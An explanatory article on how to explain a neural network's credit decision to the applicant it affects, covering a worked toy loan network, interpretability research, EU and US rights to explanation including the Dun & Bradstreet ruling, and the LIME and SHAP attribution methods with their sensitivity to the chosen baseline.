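# Explaining a neural network's decision to the person it affects

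## Why a neural network's decision is hard to explain in ordinary words

A neural network is a computer program that turns one set of numbers into another through many small, simple calculations. Engineers choose the general shape of the calculation, and a training procedure then adjusts the details until the outputs fit a large collection of past examples, so nobody writes down the rules the network follows. A program that gets its behaviour from data like this is called a learned model. Learned models now help decide who gets a loan or a job interview and what a medical scan shows. The people affected mostly have no technical training, and they often ask why a decision was made. Researchers in the field of explainable AI try to answer them.

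Lending is a good example of the difficulty because almost everyone understands a refused loan and lenders already use such networks. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (2025) describes networks that help predict credit default from people's transactions, and reports a deployment to more than 100 million users. *CADENCE* (2026), a paper on forecasting businesses' cash flow, describes PRAGMA, a family of networks, the largest of which has a billion adjustable numbers. PRAGMA's developers trained the family on 24 billion banking events from 26 million people, then adapted it to credit scoring and other tasks.

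### A refused loan

A network with a billion numbers is too large to show on a page, so this example uses a much smaller one. In it, a bank looks at three facts about each applicant: income I, in units of 10,000 euros; savings S, in units of 1,000 euros; and the number of missed payments M. These three inputs form the first layer of the network. The middle layer, which engineers call the hidden layer, has three units. Each unit multiplies some of the inputs by fixed numbers, adds up the results, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. The last layer combines the three outputs into a score, and the bank grants the loan if the score is 4 or more.

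One applicant earns 30,000 euros, has 1,000 euros saved and has missed one payment, so I = 3, S = 1 and M = 1.

| Part of the network | Rule | Value for this applicant |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | max(0, I − M) | max(0, 3 − 1) = 2 |
| h2 | max(0, S − 2M) | max(0, 1 − 2) = 0 |
| h3 | max(0, S − 6) | max(0, 1 − 6) = 0 |
| Score | h1 + h2 − 2·h3 | 2 + 0 − 0 = 2 |

The score is 2, which falls short of 4, and the bank refuses the loan.

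The fixed numbers in the rules (the 2 in front of M, the 6, the −2 in front of h3, and the ones that normally go unwritten) are the network's nine weights, which are the same for every applicant. The values in the right-hand column for h1, h2 and h3 are activations, which change with each person. Training sets the weights. It starts from arbitrary values, computes scores for past borrowers whose repayment record the bank knows, measures how far off the scores are, and slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that shrinks the error, repeating this many times. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

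When the applicant asks why, the bank could hand over the table, which lists all the network's operations and weights. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) points out that revealing these always gives a perfectly complete explanation of a network. The applicant can check each line by hand and will find no mistake.

But the applicant wanted to know whether the trouble was the income, the savings or the missed payment, and the formula uses all three without singling out any of them. The applicant could work out what to do next only by trying different numbers in the formula. The formula also doesn't show whether the rule makes sense. In h1, one missed payment cancels 10,000 euros of income, with no explanation of why it counts so much. The treatment of savings is stranger. For someone with one missed payment, the first 2,000 euros of savings add nothing to the score,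 the next 4,000 raise it, and every further thousand lowers it by a point. Perhaps past borrowers who had large savings and still wanted a loan really did repay less often, or perhaps the bank's records held a few odd cases. The weights would be the same either way. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, observes that someone who asks "why?" about a rejected credit application wants a justification in terms of reasons, and not just an account of causes. The table gives a complete account of the causes but doesn't justify the decision.

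### What an expert can read off the weights

An engineer can more or less read the reason for a decision off a network's weights when there are nine of them, but not when there are millions, so the applicant's lack of training is not the only obstacle. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code are enough to define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students come to understand those lines in class. After training, the network has millions of weights. A researcher can inspect every weight and compute any activation, and still cannot say how the network tells a cat from a dog.

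Lillicrap and Kording think a neural network's decision is hard to explain because a full explanation would be too long. Noughts and crosses allows 255,168 different games, yet three rules are enough never to lose, so a person can hold the whole strategy in mind. Nobody knows a comparably short set of rules for Go. A network that plays Go well has learned a great many details about the game, and Lillicrap and Kording doubt that anyone could condense them to a page and still have something that works.

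Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, notes that engineers model fluid flow with equations that ignore individual particles. A description of a network might likewise succeed without including individual weights. Lillicrap and Kording had considered a similar comparison between the brain and the temperature and pressure of a gas, but thought it weak because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable, whereas each cell in a brain may carry its own history. Trained weights seem more like the cells than the atoms. Both arguments rely on analogy, though, and whether a coarser description is enough is partly an empirical question. Researchers have since built tools that extract millions of candidate patterns from a network's activations, but Barez and colleagues, who survey those tools, report that the resulting explanations are often incomplete.

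Looking at the coarser level of single units may not make a decision easier to explain, because nothing in training requires a unit to match an ordinary concept. If one unit stood for "unreliable payer" and another for "comfortable income", an engineer could see which were active and write the letter from that. But in the toy network, h1 subtracts a count of missed payments from a sum of money, and bankers have no word for the result. Missed payments also feed into both h1 and h2, so no one part of the network handles them alone.

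In large networks the mixing goes much further. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a single unit that responds to city names, date formats, bits of programming language and proper names, depending on the context. Such a unit is called polysemantic. A leading explanation for polysemantic units, the superposition hypothesis, is that networks store more concepts than they have units. Suppose three concepts must share two units. The first concept can switch on unit 1, the second unit 2, and the third both at once. As long as the concepts rarely appear together, later layers can tell them apart, but each unit now responds to two concepts, so its activation alone does not show which one is present. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and that polysemantic units can arise even where there are enough units for every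 concept. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), units that respond to one concept and units that respond to many can also exist in the same layer. An engineer may therefore find a unit that is easy to interpret, but the applicant's missed payment may well show up as a pattern across many units, each of which also responds to other concepts.

The pattern behind a decision may also match no human concept. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that people and machines divide the world into different concepts, and propose inventing new words for the machines' concepts. They largely concede that ordinary language can describe anything at enough length, but argue that a long description is too clumsy to think with. Their best example is somewhat encouraging: researchers extracted unfamiliar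 chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human, and taught them to four top grandmasters. People can therefore learn at least some machine concepts, but a loan applicant reading a letter from the bank lacks the kind of expertise that the grandmasters brought to the task.

### Explanations for engineers and explanations for everyone else

Much of what researchers call explanation was not meant for the person a decision affects. *Explaining Explanations to Society* (Gilpin, Testart and colleagues, 2019) separates inside explanations from outside ones. Inside explanations serve people inside the field, who want to debug a system or check that it is reliable. Outside explanations serve the public, officials and others affected by the output, and have to show why the output happened and how it could have changed. In the paper's example, an applicant who is refused a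 loan would want to know which attribute held them back and what would have to be different, such as an income 1,000 dollars a month higher.

The part of a network that most interests an engineer may be irrelevant to the person affected by its decision. In the toy network, that part is the unit h3, which makes large savings count against people and may be a fault. But h3 is zero for this applicant, who has 1,000 euros saved, so explaining it to them would waste their time.

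A record of a program's reasoning can fail as an explanation even when it is written in readable symbols. In the late 1970s and 1980s, engineers built expert systems, programs that followed explicit rules taken from specialists and could print out every step of their reasoning. Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018), in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, recall that these printouts were hard to follow even for developers and largely unintelligible to users, because human specialists did not recognise the reasoning in them. Preece and colleagues also remark that developers, theorists and ethicists write most of the research literature, while users, among whom they count the people a decision affects, contribute little.

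A later count suggests that few researchers check with those users. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, collected 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found that 128, or 0.7 percent, tested their explanations on people. Their keyword search will have missed some, but they note that even ten times as many would be only 7 percent.

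### Faithful and intelligible

Sarkar describes explaining a single prediction as a translation "from the language of computation to the language of practice". The translation can fail by being unfaithful or unintelligible. An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the network reached its output, whether or not anyone finds it convincing, and intelligible if the person who receives it can understand and use it. Gilpin, Testart and colleagues ask for explanations that are both, but improving one quality can make the other worse.

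The table for the refused loan is faithful but nearly useless to most applicants. The bank could instead write "You have too little saved," which anyone can understand but which wrongly implies that more savings are always better. In this network, another 1,000 euros would leave the applicant's score at 2, and savings above 6,000 euros start to lower a score. The bank could add those conditions to the letter and explain how missed payments change the effect of savings, but after a few more sentences it would have written out the formula again.

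This is tolerable for a network with nine weights. But a letter to an applicant can hold only so much detail before it overwhelms the reader, however large the network, so Sarkar argues that explanations must leave out a greater share of the detail as networks grow.

In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) found that people strongly preferred reasons written in plain English to highlighted words. They showed 166 participants two explanations of why a program had labelled a product review as fake or genuine. One highlighted the words that had weighed most in the program's decision, according to a standard calculation. For the other, a language model wrote out reasons, such as a contradiction in the reviewer's story. On a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (written reasons much better), the written reasons averaged 1.31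 for understandability and 1.22 for trust. However, the language model was instructed to work from the text of the review and from cues that people in earlier interviews said they relied on. Naveed and colleagues did not test whether the written reasons were true of the program, so the ratings show only that people preferred them. They acknowledge this limit and describe a dilemma between faithful explanations that are unintelligible and intelligible ones that may not be faithful.

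That matters because trust was one of the things that increased. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues consider it unethical to raise users' trust with a simplified description whose limits they cannot understand.

A short explanation can still be true. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) distinguishes reducing detail from misrepresenting. "Your missed payment lowered your score" leaves out nearly everything about the toy network, but it is true because h1 would have been 3 instead of 2 without the missed payment. "More savings would always have helped" is also short, but it is false. Anyone can check both sentences against the table. Nobody can do this by hand for a network with a billion weights, and researchers have proved limits on what simple explanations can capture.

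Even a true and readable explanation may lead to more questions. If a bank tells an applicant that a missed payment lowered their score, the applicant can ask why missed payments count, and then why that is a good reason. This raises the question of whether every explanation needs a further one and, if so, where the bank may stop.

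## Finding out what the person is asking and what the law entitles them to

An applicant who asks "Why did you refuse me?" could mean at least four things. They may want to know why the bank refused them when it lent to someone much like them, what they could change before applying again, whether somebody made a mistake, or whether the decision was fair. A true answer to one of these questions can be useless to a person who meant another. "You missed a payment" may well explain why a friend got the loan and the applicant didn't, but it doesn't help an applicant who wants to know what to do next, because they can't undo a missed payment.

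*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) reports that researchers use at least five definitions of "explanation". It adopts the one closest to how lawyers use the word, which defines an explanation as an answer to a question, spoken or implied, that helps its audience understand something. By this definition, a bank can't tell whether it has explained a refusal until it knows what the applicant was asking.

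### Why this and not that

In 2019 the computer scientist Tim Miller reviewed what philosophers, psychologists and cognitive scientists had learned about how people explain things to one another. He thought researchers in explainable AI mostly relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. One of his main findings was that why-questions are contrastive. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of an alternative, which they often leave unstated. Miller calls what happened the fact and the alternative the foil.

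A good answer to a contrastive question names a difference between the fact and the foil and leaves out what they share. Suppose the bank requires a score of 4 for the loan, and the refused applicant knows three people who got it.

| Person | Income (euros) | Savings (euros) | Missed payments | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 30,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 2 |
| Ana | 30,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 4 |
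| Ben | 30,000 | 4,000 | 1 | 4 |
| Carla | 50,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 4 |

If a refused applicant asks "Why me and not Ana?", the answer is that they missed a payment. Income can't be the answer, even though it goes into both scores, because Ana earns the same. If the applicant is comparing themselves with Ben, the answer is savings, and if with Carla, it is income. All three answers are true of the network, and an applicant who hears only one might reasonably take it for the whole reason. Many applicants have no particular person in mind and are comparing the refusal with the approval they hoped for, so the bank has to choose which difference to mention.

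The foil can also be an earlier decision about the same person. If the bank lent to the applicant last year but refuses now, either the applicant's circumstances have changed or the bank has changed its network, and each case calls for a different letter.

Miller also found that people pick one or two causes from many and favour the unusual ones, so a missed payment seems a more natural explanation than an ordinary income. They tend to find causes more satisfying than statistics such as "people like you often default". They also treat explaining as part of a conversation, in which the explainer tries to tell the listener what they don't already know. Much of the research behind these findings concerned human behaviour and everyday events, so applying it to neural networks takes some guesswork. Short, selective answers are also risky, because the bank may leave out the cause that the applicant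 could have disputed.

### Matching the answer to the question

| What the applicant wants to know | What would answer it | For the refused loan |
|---|---|---|
| Why me and not someone like me? | A difference between the two cases | Ana had no missed payment |
| What can I change? | A change that this person can make and that would lead to approval | 3,000 euros more in savings |
| Was it a mistake? | The facts the bank used and where it got them | Income of 30,000 euros, savings of 1,000 euros, one missed payment, and the source of each |
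| Was it fair? | Evidence about the rule and its effect on different groups | Repayment records of people who had missed a payment |

The best answer to "What can I change?" depends on the person as well as the network. An extra 20,000 euros of income would also bring the score to 4, but few people can arrange that. Finding the easiest change for someone requires searching through the possible inputs and knowing something about what that person can do.

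Answering questions about mistakes and fairness requires information from outside the network. The network processes wrong and right facts the same way, so even a perfect account of the calculation would not show that the missed payment belonged to somebody with a similar name. The applicant could spot the error in a plain list of the facts used. If the bank then corrected the record, the score would be 4 and the applicant would get the loan. Fairness is harder to judge because a single case contains very little evidence about it. Somebody has to look at the records of many borrowers to find out whether the rule about missed payments predicts default, or whether it falls more heavily on one group than another.

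Ideally the bank would ask the applicant which of these they meant. But the letter usually goes out before anyone has asked anything, so lawmakers have had to decide what explanation everyone should get. Sovrano and colleagues point out that a company may write legally required explanations for an average customer rather than for each individual.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

In the European Union, the main source of such rights is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs how organisations use information about people. Article 22 restricts decisions a machine makes alone that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can contest the decision, give their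 own view and demand that a human step in. Article 15 lets people obtain the data an organisation holds on them and, after an automated decision, "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "explanation" appears only in the preamble, which is not binding by itself, so lawyers argued for years over whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation.

The Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled that argument in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025). A mobile operator in Austria had refused to give or extend a contract costing 10 euros a month to a woman the Court calls CK. The operator relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that sells credit assessments, which rated her as not creditworthy enough.

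CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to disclose meaningful information about the logic. The company went to court, arguing that because of a trade secret it did not have to tell her more than it already had. It had given her a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data about her had received "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this was not enough for CK to understand how the company had arrived at the score.

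In unit h1 of the toy network, the weights on income and missed payments are the same size, so a bank could truthfully write that the two have "equal weighting". An applicant would not learn from this that one missed payment cancels 10,000 euros of income.

CK had won, but she still had no explanation. She asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, and the city refused on the ground that Dun & Bradstreet had done enough, although the company had sent her nothing further since the ruling. She then sued before the Vienna Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out what the company owed her. The expert's minimum list was long:

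- the personal data that went into each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value

So that CK could check all this, the expert also wanted a list of scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and the six months after her own score. For the refused loan, the expert's intervals would include savings from 0 to 2,000 euros, a range in which someone with one missed payment gains nothing by saving more.

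The information Dun & Bradstreet had sent CK suggested that her credit standing was very good, but the assessment behind the refusal had found her unable to afford even 10 euros a month. The company may have described a different calculation from the one it ran for the operator, so the Vienna court wanted the information checked. The court reasoned that if people could not verify what a company told them, any company could supply false information and the right would be worthless. It referred the matter to the Court of Justice in February 2022.

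### What the Court decided

The Court held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of the result it reached. The company has to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The Court inferred this from the purpose of the right, which is to let people express their view and contest the decision. They can't do that properly without understanding the reasons. In the terms used for explaining neural networks, the explanation has to be both faithful and intelligible.

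The Court held that a company cannot meet its duty to explain by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It also cannot refuse on the ground that the calculation is too complicated to explain. The bank in the loan example would therefore fall short if it sent the applicant only the table of units and weights, even if the table were complete. It would still owe an explanation if its network had a billion weights instead of nine.

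The Court suggested that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far a change in the person's data would have led to a different result. An example is "With 3,000 euros more in savings, you would have got the loan." That sentence alone would probably not be enough, because it does not mention the missed payment, and the Court also said that people must be able to understand which of their data the company used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that they must understand how the company used that data. A cautious bank would name all three facts and say how changing each would have affected the outcome.

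The Court separated the right to an explanation from the right to check one's data, and did not go through the expert's list item by item. The opening words of Article 15, which cover access to personal data in general, let CK check whether her address or date of birth is correct. If Dun & Bradstreet had withheld the profile it made for the operator, she could demand that too. If the profile differed from the score she had received, the company had to explain the difference.

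The Court answered the Vienna court's worry about false explanations less directly. The words "actually applied" mean that a company breaks the law if it describes a calculation it did not use. But the Court did not say that the explanation must contain enough for the person to detect this. CK could detect the discrepancy because the company's favourable account was inconsistent with a refusal. If the false account had been unfavourable, she would have had little reason to doubt it.

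### Trade secrets

Austrian law had favoured the company in the dispute because, as a rule, it denied people access to their data if that would compromise a business or trade secret. EU law defines a trade secret as information that is not generally known, has commercial value because it is secret, and belongs to someone who has taken reasonable steps to protect it. A credit agency's scoring formula could plausibly meet all three conditions.

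The Court held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the case and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's data, which matters for the expert's list of a year's scores. A national law cannot fix the outcome in advance, and the person should not end up with nothing.

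This makes secrecy less of an obstacle. Without revealing its formula, a company can usually tell someone which facts it used and what would have changed the result. If there is a dispute over whether the explanation is true, the authority or court can look at the formula. The Court of Justice does not decide the underlying dispute in cases like this, so it left the court in Vienna to decide exactly what CK should receive.

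### Rights beyond the GDPR

The GDPR right has a gap because Article 22 covers only decisions that a machine makes alone. The Court narrowed this gap in 2023 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score draws strongly on it. A credit agency can therefore owe an explanation for another company's refusal. But if a bank employee seriously considers the application and treats the score as one piece of evidence among several, the applicant may fall outside Article 22.

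For loans, Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 fills much of this gap. It applies whenever a lender's assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. The applicant can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. The directive required member states to apply these rules through national law from 20 November 2026, so applicants have to rely on their own country's version. The directive doesn't cover mortgages or most loans above 100,000 euros.

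In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. This applies whether a person or a network made the decision. The lender cannot just write that the applicant failed to reach the required score. However, the official commentary on Regulation B allows a lender to name a factor without saying how or why it counted against the applicant. In the loan example, the bank could write "savings" to the applicant with 1,000 euros saved. It could write the same to someone with the same income and missed payment but 9,000 euros saved, who would score 3 because the network penalises savings above 6,000 euros. Neither applicant could tell from the letter whether their savings were too low or too high.

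The EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, contains a broader right in Article 86, and the European Commission's *Article 86* page gives the current text. The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act lists the systems in an annex, which includes credit scoring. The decision doesn't have to be fully automated. Because the explanation must cover the system's role, a bank would have to say whether the network's output determined the decision or only informed an employee.

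BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European consumers' federation, reads Article 86 in light of the Dun & Bradstreet judgment. BEUC argues that an explanation should help people recognise breaches of the AI Act, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight, and complain to the authorities. This would partly answer "Was it fair?". The reading is ambitious because Article 86 mentions only the system's role and the main elements of the decision, and BEUC itself asks for official guidelines to confirm it. BEUC also wants organisations to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to promptly say why if they think they owe no explanation.

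Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already provides the right. An opinion piece by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the GDPR may therefore limit its effect. The new credit rules further narrow its scope for ordinary consumer loans. Article 86 probably matters more in areas such as hiring, where an employer may use a system's ranking but leave the final choice to a manager.

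### Which rights apply now

It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. Austria's Sozialministerium (2025), the social affairs ministry, told consumers in a manual that the right would apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act because, according to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. For systems in the annex that covers credit scoring, the amendment postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, and most duties attached to high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

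Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the amendment did not postpone, so its start date is still 2 August 2026. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk have not started to apply. A lawyer for an applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the annex, which already lists credit scoring.

Another provision weakens that reply. The amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), revises Article 111. Under the revised article, the Act covers organisations using high-risk systems already in service before the postponed date only if the design of those systems changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030. Read literally, the article would let a private bank keep using a network from 2026 for years without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86.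 An applicant in December 2026 would do better to rely on the GDPR and the new credit rules.

| Law | When it covers a refused loan | What the applicant can ask for | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | A machine alone made the decision, or produced a score on which the lender drew strongly | The procedure and principles actually applied, and the personal data used | May 2018 |
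| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The lender's assessment involved automated processing | An explanation of the assessment, and a review | 20 November 2026, through national laws |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The lender relied on a high-risk system and no other EU law gives the right | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 on paper, but perhaps unusable before 2 December 2027 |
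| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Any refusal of credit | The specific principal reasons | The 1970s |

### When the organisation that must explain lacks the evidence

All these laws assume that the organisation dealing with the applicant can find out what happened. Jankov and Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026), argue that it often can't. An automated decision may pass through a data supplier, a software company, a cloud service and the bank's own business rules, and each organisation may hold only part of the record. Companies that connect an outside AI service to their own software often store the inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the settings, the threshold or the processing that followed. Suppliers also update their models, so a system tested in spring may behave differently by autumn.

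Even in the toy example, an incomplete record can produce a false explanation. Suppose the bank's log contains the applicant's three facts, the score of 2 and the word "refused", but not the threshold. In the month after the refusal, the bank lowers the threshold from 4 to 3. When the applicant asks what would have made the difference, an employee runs the current system and replies that 2,000 euros more in savings would have been enough. Those savings would have raised the score only to 3, which was still too low under the original threshold. Because the log is consistent with both thresholds, neither the employee nor the applicant would notice the error.

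Sovrano and colleagues describe how the AI Act requires the company that supplies a high-risk system to document the system's design and logic, and to tell the organisation using it how to interpret its outputs. The bank would use this information when writing to an applicant. But these duties are among those the amendment postponed to December 2027, so until then a bank that wants the information has to secure it by contract.

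A bank that runs its own network can avoid much of the trouble by saving the inputs, the version of the network and the threshold with every decision. For the toy network that means nine weights, the formula and one number. A bank that buys its scores has to get the supplier to agree, before the first refusal, to keep old versions and rerun them on request, because nobody can reconstruct a deleted version.

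## Saying which facts about the person counted most

A bank that has kept an applicant's facts, its network and its threshold can rerun the decision with some of the facts changed and see how the score changes. The best-known methods for finding which facts counted most rely on such reruns. They produce an attribution, a list that gives each input a number for its share in the result. If the list for the refused loan has savings at −2.5 and income at −1, the bank can write that low savings were a main reason for the refusal.

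An attribution is a post-hoc explanation, one that a separate method, the explainer, produces afterwards for a model not designed to be readable. Two popular explainers, LIME and SHAP, need only a model's inputs and outputs, so they can run on a network of any size.

### LIME: a simple sum near one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. A network may be far too complicated to sum up as a whole and still behave roughly like a weighted sum for cases close to one applicant. LIME finds that sum in four steps:

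1. Make many altered copies of the applicant's case.
2. Run the network on each copy and record the score.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the real case.
4. Fit a weighted sum with only a few terms to the recorded scores, so that errors on the closest copies matter most.

The fit in step 4 minimizes the total of π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² over all copies z. f(z) is the network's score for a copy, g(z) is the simple sum's estimate of that score, and π(z) is the copy's weight. Ribeiro and colleagues set the weight to exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the real case and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. The coefficients of the fitted sum are the attribution.

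LIME can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a program that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94 percent accuracy on test posts. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training posts, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism group.

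The result depends on how much the copies differ from the applicant. Suppose the bank changes only the applicant's savings and, for simplicity, weights all copies equally. With savings of 0, 1,000 and 2,000 euros, the score is always 2, so savings get a coefficient of 0. If the copies run from 0 to 4,000 euros, the scores are 2, 2, 2, 3 and 4, and the best-fitting line rises by 0.5 for every thousand euros. From 0 to 10,000 euros, the slope drops to about 0.15, because the range now includes savings above 6,000 euros, where extra savings lower the score. LIME also picks its copies at random, so two runs on the same applicant can give different results. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines this source of uncertainty.

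Gradient methods measure how the score responds to a tiny change in each input. For this applicant they give 1 for income, 0 for savings and −1 for missed payments. Savings get 0 because raising them from 1,000 to 2,000 euros leaves the score at 2. The 0 describes the network correctly, but a letter based on it would leave out savings, even though another 3,000 euros in savings would have got the applicant the loan.

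### SHAP: dividing up the difference

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a method that comes from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a payoff that several players earn together. The players join one at a time, and each player's share is the amount they add on joining, averaged over every possible order. In SHAP the players are the inputs, and the payoff is the difference between the applicant's score and the score of a comparison case, called the baseline.

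The share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |T|! · (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ]

where:

- n is the number of inputs, here three.
- T is a group of inputs that does not include i. The sum runs over all such groups, including the empty one, and |T| is the number of inputs in the group.
- v(T) is the score when the inputs in T have the applicant's values and something else fills in for the rest.
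- v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) is therefore the change in score when input i also takes the applicant's value.
- The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in T come before i. With three inputs it is 1/3 if T is empty or holds both of the others, and 1/6 if T holds one.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only these shares have three properties at once. The shares add up to the whole difference, an absent input gets nothing, and if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, its share doesn't fall. These properties don't determine how to fill in missing inputs, so someone must choose a method before the proof applies.

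The missing inputs have to be filled in because a network with three inputs can't run on two. In Lundberg and Lee's definition, v(T) is the average score among people who share the applicant's values for the inputs in T. That average is hard to estimate, so in practice explainers often draw the missing values from applicants in general, or use a single baseline case, which is the easiest to work by hand.

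### The refused loan against two baselines

Suppose a typical applicant at this bank earns 40,000 euros, has 4,000 euros saved and has missed no payments. With I = 4, S = 4 and M = 0, the score is 8. The refused applicant's score is 2, so there is a 6-point difference to divide among the facts. Each row of the table starts from the typical applicant and swaps in the refused applicant's facts one at a time.

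| Order of swapping | Score along the way | Income | Savings | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, S, M | 8, 7, 4, 2 | −1 | −3 | −2 |
| I, M, S | 8, 7, 4, 2 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| S, I, M | 8, 5, 4, 2 | −1 | −3 | −2 |
| S, M, I | 8, 5, 3, 2 | −1 | −3 | −2 |
| M, I, S | 8, 5, 4, 2 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| M, S, I | 8, 5, 3, 2 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Average | | −1 | −2.5 | −2.5 |

Savings and missed payments interact through the unit h2, so whichever comes first lowers the score by 3 points and the other lowers it by 2. Averaging over the orders splits the overlap equally between them.

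Suppose the bank instead compares the same person with an applicant who earns 80,000 euros, has 3,000 euros saved, has missed no payments and scores 11. The same procedure divides the 9-point difference between their scores.

| | Against the typical applicant | Against the well-paid applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −1 | −5 |
| Savings | −2.5 | −1.5 |
| Missed payments | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Total | −6 | −9 |

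Income is the smallest reason in one column and the largest in the other. Both columns are correct, and the network and the applicant are the same in each. Only the comparison differs. If a bank writes "the main reason was your income", it needs to mention the comparison, because the sentence is true only for that comparison.

The shares are also easy to misread. Someone who sees −2.5 beside savings may expect to gain 2.5 points by saving as much as the typical applicant, but with 4,000 euros saved their score would rise by only 2 points, from 2 to 4. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) argue that explanations like these often don't mean what people expect. They want the provider to state what a reader can and cannot conclude.

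### Choosing the comparison

A typical applicant is a sensible baseline for people who want to know what set them apart from most applicants, but those who want to know what kept them from passing would learn more from a comparison with people who only just passed. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that the official commentary on the US credit rules accepts either approach. The commentary's two examples compare the applicant with the average among people at or slightly above the passing score, and with the average among all applicants. The paper also describes a procedure by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo that uses Shapley's method to divide the gap between a refused applicant and an approved reference profile, then reports the largest shares as the reasons.

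The choice of comparison matters even among people who only just passed. Ana, Ben and Carla all scored exactly 4, and each differs from the refused applicant in a single fact, so a comparison with any one of them attributes the whole 2-point gap to that fact. If a bank averaged the three comparisons, it would report missed payments, savings and income as equal reasons, at two thirds of a point each.

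Some baselines are hard to defend. In their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) note that many gradient tools set every input of the baseline to zero. Here, that baseline is someone with no income, no savings and no missed payments. Compared with that person, the refused applicant's income gets a share of +2.5, so the applicant would read that their income had counted in their favour.

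Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measured how much the baseline matters in simulated credit records. Their model was a collection of decision trees, but the Shapley calculation works the same way for a neural network. In each of five runs, they compared each of 400 refused applicants with 50 people who had narrowly passed, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the applicant. Switching between these two comparison groups changed the leading reason for 32 percent of applicants. When they kept the comparison group the same and replaced the model with the true default risk, which they knew from the simulation, the leading reason changed for 7 percent. In this simulation, then, the choice of comparison group affected the stated reason far more than the model's errors did.

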